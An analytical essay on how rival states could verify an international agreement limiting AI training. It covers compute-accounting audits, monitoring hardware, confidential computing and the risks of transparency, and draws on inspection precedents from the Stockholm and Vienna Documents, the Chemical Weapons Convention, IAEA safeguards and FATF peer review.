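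**Monitoring devices** could give the clearest picture of what chips are doing. Network taps check for traffic that does not match the declared work. The strongest versions require new hardware, and they are useless if the data is encrypted and nobody shares the key. Power sensors are simpler but less precise. Security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but they have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

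Devices built into chips would also take a long time to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the devices would become common between late 2031 and early 2034. That leaves little time, because Ansari expects the few countries that now dominate chipmaking to lose their power to impose them between about 2032 and 2036.

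**Inspectors** can already count chips, trace cables and check seals, but inspections take a lot of staff and cannot be continuous. Inspectors also cannot tell which program is running by looking at a rack of chips. They are therefore most useful alongside the other methods, for example to check that nobody has tampered with a power meter.

Spying does not fit this ranking because a state does it without the other's permission. It is also the only one of the six layers that the United States and China certainly already use on each other. But a government may be unable to publish what its spies have found without exposing them, so third countries will find it hard to judge its accusations.

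### Searching one data centre for a secret run

Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which works roughly like an audit. Suppose two states have promised not to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and a company declares a data centre with 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice.

Over 90 days, the site has 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours. A run at the limit would take 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600), or about 6.9 million chip-hours. That is only 16 per cent of the total, so the checking side has to account for the other work fairly precisely. The company declares the following:

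| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 28 |
| Small training runs | 7 |
| Idle or under repair | 6 |
| Unexplained | 2.2 |

Inspectors first count the chips, since 3,500 undeclared ones could complete the secret run in under 90 days. They then check the 8.2 million idle and unexplained chip-hours, which could conceal the run. Power meters can show whether they do. If a busy chip draws 1 kilowatt and an idle one 0.2, the site should have used about 36.6 gigawatt-hours without the secret run. The run would add about 5.5 gigawatt-hours, raising the reading by 15 per cent, which would be hard to miss.

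A more careful cheat would hide the run in the declared work. If customers' requests took only 21 million of the declared 28 million chip-hours, the other 7 million would be enough for the run, and the power readings would look normal. To catch this, the checking side would repeat random pieces of the declared work on equipment that both sides trust. It would find that the work takes only three-quarters of the time the company declared.

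An honest but inefficient company could fail this test too. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies run their chips more efficiently. American engineers might then have to advise Chinese data centres, or the other way round, but the gains would be limited and the company could pay for the help. If a gap remained, the checking side could ask for an explanation before demanding more access, a pause in the site's work or penalties.

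The 2.2 million unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. But four such sites would together have 8.8 million, which is enough, even though each would pass on its own. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier AI. Scher and Thiergart propose letting small groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. A slow link can carry text answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. This may not work for long, because newer training methods need far less communication.

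Even a perfect audit of all four declared sites would not detect an undeclared fifth. Evidence of that site would have to come from chip records, staff or spies.

### The danger of being transparent

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring is often risky for the state that accepts it. The detection formula in an earlier section left out this risk. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring state too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

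In their model, state A monitors state B, which could arm in secret. If A has to rely on its own intelligence, a deal is possible only if

**d[a + q(1 − a)]S ≥ da(W − V) − k**

As before, d is the weight a state puts on the next round and q is the chance of detection. The other quantities are:

- a is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and k is its cost.
- S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war.
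- W is what B could obtain once armed.
- V is what B gets if the deal collapses.

The left side is the most B could expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it could expect to gain.

Suppose peace is worth 10 to the two states together, and a conflict would leave A with 4.5 and B with 3.5. Then S is 2 and V is 3.5. Let W = 8, d = 0.9, a = 0.3 and k = 0.1. With q = 0.1, the left side is about 0.67 and the right side 1.12, so B would cheat. If inspections raised q to 0.6 and revealed nothing else, the left side would be about 1.30 and a deal would be possible. A would have to leave B at least 5.22 to keep it from cheating, so A could keep at most 4.78. But if what the inspectors learned also raised A's conflict payoff from 4.5 to 5, A would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and B would have good reason to refuse the inspections.

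Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through three periods of arms competition. They argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors before the 2003 war, although it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

In the model, arming in secret costs B k. But training a frontier AI system can also earn money, so for AI k could be negative. The right side would then be larger, and A would need better monitoring to deter B from cheating.

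### Weights, military workloads and chip locations

The risk a state takes by being transparent about AI depends on what it reveals. Chip locations are probably the least dangerous thing to disclose. They could help a rival choose targets to attack, but large data centres are hard to hide from satellites anyway. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A system that revealed only a chip's general area would expose even less, although governments would still want to keep some military sites secret.

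**Model weights** are far more sensitive. Unlike a missile inspector, someone inspecting weights could leave with a copy of the model. The owner would lose its lead and might not notice, because its own files would still be there. No government that regards its best model as a strategic asset will let a rival's inspectors handle the files directly.

**Military workloads** are the hardest to check because the work and much of the information around it are secret. For example, a rival could infer from a sudden rise in a military data centre's power use that an operation is coming. The two governments could exempt military sites, but each would then suspect the other of moving forbidden training runs there. Vaynman and Volpe call this situation the dead zone.

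### Checking without revealing secrets

Supporters of verification reply that a check can keep each side's secrets hidden. Suppose Washington wants to know whether a Chinese model can help design a pathogen. Beijing will not hand over the model, and Washington will not hand over its test questions because Chinese engineers could use them to prepare the model to pass. Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, could help. Each side would supply its material encrypted, a program that both had approved would run the test, and the chip would sign the result. The governments would see only "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the American developer Anthropic.

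The device's output can be tiny compared with the secret. A device limited to sending out one kilobyte a day would need more than two million years to leak a one-terabyte model. Short secrets are harder to protect, though. A new training method might fit on a single page, so the two sides would need to check what leaves the device as well as how much.

This seems to avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, but only if both governments trust the device. The model's owner fears the device will leak the model, while the side doing the checking fears it will produce a false result. Chinese officials would have to trust a chip from the American company Nvidia, which puts the secret keys into its chips when it makes them. If the chip came from China's Huawei, American officials would have the same problem.

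Baker and colleagues suggest splitting control of a small, separate computing centre. The checking side would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the result. The other government would control the surrounding building, search everyone who left and block radio signals, so it could trust that nothing got out. Such a centre could also repeat the work sampled in the audit. Meters and network taps would still have to go inside the data centres. Both sides could use the same simple, published design for these devices, watch them being made and take random ones apart.

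Taking devices apart helps only if the engineers recognise what they find, and a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake. Ansari thinks that even a powerful state could not secretly alter thousands of finished chips one by one. The greater danger is a flaw added at the design stage or in the factory, which would then be in every device. Ansari therefore recommends equipment that shows signs of tampering, since no one can guarantee that it is unbreakable. This is a sensible standard for dealing with a state that tampers with chips in its own data centres, but it is less reassuring to a government whose secrets have already leaked.

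A third party might be easier to trust than a rival, but according to Baker and colleagues, an international body would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence capabilities. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to interview staff. However, few third countries could judge the chips for themselves.

Some designs would also let an outside authority slow down or disable chips used to break the rules. Checking a promise does not require this power, and Ansari expects many states to reject it as a threat to their sovereignty. Two governments that want to install monitoring devices would be better off leaving it out.

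Even perfect equipment must reveal the fact it was built to check, and a state that benefits from uncertainty about its strength may refuse to reveal even that. For example, Washington might infer that China is behind from a truthful report that China has trained no model above a certain size. Coe and Vaynman found a similar fear in Britain between the world wars, when the government resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses.

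Baker and colleagues recommend testing the technology before any government depends on it, first in pilot projects and then by inviting the best security experts to attack the devices. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a model whose weights are already public, because neither side would lose anything if the equipment failed.

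## How sovereign states have agreed to inspection

The Stockholm Document of 1986 is the strongest example of a voluntary agreement that let inspectors in. Thirty-five states from both sides of the Cold War adopted it by consensus. It was politically but not legally binding, yet it gave each state the right to inspect the others' military activities, and the host could not refuse an inspection.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

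States had agreed to much less in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. They were to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days in advance. On Soviet territory, this rule applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. Inviting foreign observers was optional. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986) described compliance over the following decade as "spotty to non-existent".

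New talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles. NATO wanted practical measures, including inspection. Kosaka writes in *Overcoming the Second Cold War* that the Soviet Union and its allies preferred declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

The result was much closer to NATO's position. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) required states to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, anywhere from the Atlantic to the Urals. They also had to invite observers to exercises with at least 17,000 troops.

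A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand to inspect it. It had to give reasons, but the host could not delay the visit by disputing them. The host had to answer within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors could then search on the ground, from the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. They had to finish within 48 hours of reaching the area, and their government sent a report to every participating state.

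No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Inspectors could not enter military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft, and the host's officers accompanied them throughout. But the host had to keep its restricted areas as small as possible and could not use them to hide an exercise.

The two sides bargained hard over the quota. Kosaka explains that the East wanted to limit how many inspections each state received, while the West wanted to limit how many each state could request. With three requests per state, NATO's sixteen members could have asked for 48 inspections a year. With a limit of three inspections received per state, the Warsaw Pact's seven members would face at most 21. The West accepted the East's formula but secured a quota of three inspections instead of one or two.

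East and West also argued over who would supply the inspectors' aircraft. The East feared that inspectors would use their own planes to spy, and the West did not want the host to supply them. West Germany proposed that the two states choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement", which let negotiators agree on the text but left the problem for later. In a statement attached to the document, states also promised not to use their alliances to get round the inspection system, apparently to prevent a state from using up its quota by having three allies inspect it.

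### Why Moscow changed its position

The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. On 26 June 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev took the very unusual step of inviting his ambassador in Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky, to a meeting of the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky, who favored inspections, against Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, who opposed them. Two months later, Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections. Sending the main opponent probably made it harder for the army to resist the decision.

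Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the change to Gorbachev, Grinevsky and the new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who overcame opposition from the army and the KGB. Hotta also argues that the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April was not decisive, although it might seem to explain the sudden interest in openness.

Western pressure does not explain the decision well either. By June, Britain was ready to make concessions on inspection, and West Germany had drafted a compromise that replaced inspection with stronger rules for observers. Moscow therefore accepted inspection when it might have been able to avoid it. Kosaka links this to Gorbachev's belief that political agreements would protect the country better than preparing for a very unlikely war.

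The inspections also exposed relatively little. Large exercises were already visible to satellites, and the agreement did not limit anyone's weapons. It offered reassurance that an exercise was not the start of an invasion. American officers carried out the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987, and Soviet inspectors were soon visiting NATO exercises. Kosaka credits the Stockholm Document with preparing the way for inspections under several later treaties, including the one that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

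### The Vienna Document and its decay

The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on armed forces and visits to military units to check it. It also let a state demand that another explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Later versions lowered the threshold for announcing exercises to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. The latest version dates from 2011. Every version kept the quota of three inspections a year that each state had to accept. Other states often used up this quota early in the year, leaving no inspections for a crisis.

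Russia found ways around the rules before it broke them openly. Since 1986 the rules had let states skip advance notice of an exercise if the troops themselves had no warning of it, and from 2013 Russia held very large exercises of this kind. In 2017 it declared 12,700 troops for an exercise with Belarus, just below the number that would have required it to invite observers. Western governments thought the real number was much higher.

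In January 2022, as Russian forces gathered around Ukraine before the invasion on 24 February, Lithuania said that Russia had turned its inspectors away because of the pandemic. On 26 January Russia told the other states that its exercise with Belarus was too small to require notice, and a week later it dismissed talk of an invasion as "hysteria". When other governments used the procedure for unusual military activity, Russia missed every required meeting, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026).

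By June 2025, Russia had also failed to supply its military data for 2024. Kravchenko (2025) gave the Russian delegation's reasons in *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*. He said that the data would reach states that did not supply their own, and that Western governments had already passed information about Russian targets to a "third party" that used it for attacks. He also accused more than a dozen countries of sending notices late or not at all. The United States Mission to the OSCE (2025) replied in its *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation* that Russia had opened both of the supposedly late American notices before they were due.

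Russia's complaint about targets is self-serving, since it started the war, but any state at war would worry about handing over such data. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger of transparency.

There is little prospect of repairing the Vienna Document. In June 2026 the secretary-general of the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki process, proposed modernising it, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). On 4 December Russia and Belarus replied that conditions were not right even to discuss updating conventional arms control, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026).

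A treaty would probably not have saved the Vienna Document's inspection system. Russia stopped applying the legally binding Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, well before it stopped supplying data under the Vienna Document, and withdrew from the treaty in 2023. The right to inspect worked for about 25 years among states that were not planning to attack each other, but it could not guarantee access once one of them was planning an attack.

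### A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Inspectors from an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely visit declared sites, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. The convention also lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, declared or not.

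Suppose state A believes that state B is making nerve agent at a pesticide factory. The inspection would go as follows:

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | A explains its concern to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council of 41 states | The director-general confirms receipt within an hour |
| **Possible block** | The Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request with 31 votes; A and B may not vote | 12 hours |
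| **Notice** | The director-general tells B which site the inspectors will visit | At least 12 hours before they arrive in the country |
| **Arrival** | Inspectors and B agree on the boundary of the site and watch its exits | 72 hours to agree, or B's proposed boundary applies |
| **Access** | B lets the inspectors into the site | Within 108 hours of their arrival in the country |
| **Inspection** | Inspectors look around, question staff and take samples | 84 hours, unless B agrees to more |
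| **Report** | The Council receives the findings and decides whether B broke the convention | Final report within 30 days |

The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council object, so neither China nor the United States could protect itself or an ally with a single vote, as it could under consensus.

Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access", meaning agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. B may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern in another way.

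B could have five days between learning of the inspection and opening the site. In that time it could move barrels but perhaps not remove every trace of nerve agent from pipes, drains and soil, so inspectors might still find evidence.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States and others have repeatedly accused parties of cheating. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state could respond with a request of its own. If the inspectors found nothing, because the intelligence was wrong or the accused state had removed the evidence in time, the result would be close to an official acquittal. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look.

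Governments have usually had less confrontational options than demanding an inspection. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia but invited the OPCW to test samples in England instead of demanding to see a Russian laboratory. Each year without a demand also makes the first one look more dramatic. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but a government considering a violation will know that no state has used it in 29 years.

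### Routine visits and the Additional Protocol

Most international nuclear inspections are routine and do not imply an accusation. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. Inspectors measure the material, review the accounting records, and install seals and cameras. Visits to reactors in Japan and Brazil, for example, do not embarrass either government.

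Routine inspection can miss what a state has not declared. Before 1991 inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same complex. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare much more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets states protect sensitive information during these visits.

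States can choose whether to conclude an Additional Protocol, but it is legally binding once in force, as it is for about 140 states. Iran signed one without ratifying it, applied it voluntarily for two periods and stopped in February 2021. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that inspectors had been visiting, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Other governments could easily conclude that inspection had not protected Iran and might have helped its attackers, even if the attackers had other sources of information.

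The nuclear inspection system also treats states unequally. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and their weapons programmes are exempt. An AI agreement built this way would require inspections of laboratories in Japan or Brazil but not in California or Beijing.

### Peer review without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has no treaty behind it, presses states to change their laws. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also deals with the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It has about forty members, including the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Its forty recommendations are not legally binding, but some 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them.

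In Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews, officials from other countries or international bodies assess each jurisdiction in turn. They read its laws, spend about two weeks there questioning ministries, police and banks, and then rate both the rules and how well they work. The reviewed government can comment on the draft, and the FATF publishes the report. Countries with serious weaknesses may go on a public "grey list" until they complete an agreed plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take measures against them.

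The lists matter because banks may charge more for transfers to a listed country, or refuse to make them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. Its officials accused India, a member of the FATF, of using the process against them, but Pakistan still completed 34 tasks to get off the list.

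This pressure is weaker on large economies. Reviewers criticised the United States in 2006 and again in 2016 for letting people hide behind anonymous companies. Congress passed a law against this in 2021, but in 2025 the government exempted American companies from it. No foreign bank could realistically treat the whole United States as suspect. After the invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not add Russia to either list at that point. Because the FATF decides by consensus, Russia's partners could block a listing.

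A similar review for AI could check whether a country requires companies to report incidents and whether anyone acts on the reports. China and the United States have both let foreign reviewers ask comparable questions about their banks. Such a review would not show whether a particular company had trained a forbidden model, and neither country would have much to fear from a poor rating.

### The terms that made access acceptable

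Governments accepted outsiders on fairly similar terms in all four systems:

| | Stockholm and Vienna | Chemical challenge inspection | Nuclear safeguards | FATF review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocity** | Same rights for all | Same rights for all | Nuclear-weapon states choose which sites to offer | Every member faces review |
| **Scope** | Military activities and forces | One suspected breach | Nuclear material and related work | Financial laws and how they work |
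| **Limit on visits** | Three inspections a year | 84 hours | An agreed amount of routine inspection | One full review every several years |
| **Protected areas** | Sensitive sites and equipment | Managed access | Managed access under the protocol | Confidential files |
| **Host's part** | Escorts the inspectors | Escorts them and negotiates the boundary | Escorts them and keeps the accounts | Supplies evidence and comments on the draft |
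| **Right to leave** | No legal duty to stay | 90 days' notice | Three months' notice under the treaty | At any time |

Suppose the United States and China promised not to train AI models above a certain size and checked compliance under the Stockholm terms. Each could inspect three of the other's data centres a year, with 36 hours' notice and 48 hours on site.

**Reciprocity** would still work, though equal quotas would not mean equal exposure. If one country had 40 large data centres and the other 10, three visits would cover 7.5 per cent of the first country's sites and 30 per cent of the second's. The Vienna Document dealt with this by having states with larger forces accept more of the visits that check military data. **Host participation** also carries over easily, because the host's engineers would have to operate the machines anyway. Their presence reassures the host but not the visitors,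 who would see whatever the engineers chose to put on the screen.

**Narrow scope** works for hardware because inspectors could check it without learning much about the models or what the chips had been computing. Ansari thinks the usage records that cloud companies keep for billing could be used now, but these do not cover chips that a company runs for itself.

Quotas with advance notice fail for data centres because a training run is far easier to hide than 17,000 soldiers and their tanks. When the request arrived, the host could save the forbidden run, load some permitted work and resume after the inspectors left. Each visit would interrupt the run for about 84 hours. Even if all three of the year's visits went to the same site, the host would lose only 252 hours, less than 3 per cent of the year. Short visits to a data centre would therefore be useful only if sealed meters or other devices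 kept recording between them.

**Protected areas** fail too. A Stockholm inspector could confirm that a tank division was in a field without looking inside a tank, but in a data centre the code and the model are both the secret and the evidence. Logging off the computers is a sensible precaution in a pesticide factory, but here it would hide what the inspectors had come to check. A small exempt hall could also hold the whole violation. About 800 of the chips in the earlier audit example could complete a forbidden run in a year, using that example's limit of 10²⁵ operations. Exempt halls would have to hold far fewer chips than that, and the two governments would have to count all the halls together.

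**The right to leave** becomes more dangerous because software is easy to copy. A photograph of a Soviet exercise soon went out of date, but if an inspector learned a new training method or took a copy of a model, the host could not undo that by ending the agreement. A state with a hidden copy of a supposedly deleted model could also be using it again within hours of leaving the agreement, and a longer notice period would not prevent that.

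### Gradual consent or a treaty from the start

A government that rejects outside interference could still open up in stages, as European states did:

| Stage | European precedent | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | Notice of manoeuvres, 1975 | Announce very large data centres and training runs |
| **Invited visits** | Observers at exercises, 1986 | Show the other side's engineers around a site the host has chosen |
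| **Agreed inspection** | Inspection on request, 1986 | Let the other side choose the site, within a quota |

Each stage needs the host's consent, and either government can stop before the next. The early stages prove little, since a host will announce and show only what it wants others to see. But they let both sides learn what a visit reveals and which questions cause offence.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each country could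 also do its own checking.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the permitted maximum. A run on 1,000 of the chips in the audit example would reach the banned level in 29 days, and a run of just under three days on 100 of them would need approval. The treaty would therefore affect universities and small companies as well as the leading laboratories.

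The treaty's monitoring is correspondingly intrusive. The parties would find AI chips through intelligence, police work and challenge inspections, move them into monitored data centres and check how they were used. They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and would interview researchers to enforce this. They could sanction anyone who continued and, if necessary, "disrupt" the work. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and that it might leak sensitive information. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist yet, and include a staged version that would build up to the full agreement.

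In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues make a similar case for a "pause button". They argue that countries will ignore rules without enforcement, and that enforcement without verification invites secret evasion. They also propose building limits into chips to make forbidden training technically infeasible. Their models include the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. Wassenaar is an odd choice for supporters of binding rules, because it is voluntary and works by consensus.

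Supporters of a treaty have a powerful objection to the gradual route, that it may take too long. European states needed eleven years to get from notification to inspection. Two rivals that started in 2027 and moved at the same speed would reach inspection in 2038, by which time Ansari expects a few countries to have already lost their control of chipmaking. Notification also did not build the trust that made inspection possible. Compliance with the Helsinki measures was poor for ten years, until a new Soviet leader decided he wanted an agreement. During the gradual process, a government could cite its announcements and guided tours as proof of good faith while training whatever AI models it liked.

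The strongest objection to the treaty is that it relies on checks that nobody has shown to work against a determined state. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. If the United States gave up its lead and the monitoring then missed a Chinese project, or wrongly reported one, the agreement could collapse and leave both governments more suspicious than before. The power to disrupt work in other countries is also a problem, because states that have not signed have not consented, and sabotaging their data centres would very likely be unlawful intervention. Both governments would also be accepting challenge inspections on a subject far more sensitive to them than pesticide factories, where no state has yet dared to request one.

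The objection about untested checks seems decisive for now, because neither Washington nor Beijing would sign the draft. But drafting it could still be worthwhile. NATO made its inspection proposal in January 1984, when the Soviet Union was certain to refuse it. After Gorbachev changed his mind in June 1986, the negotiators finished in less than three months.
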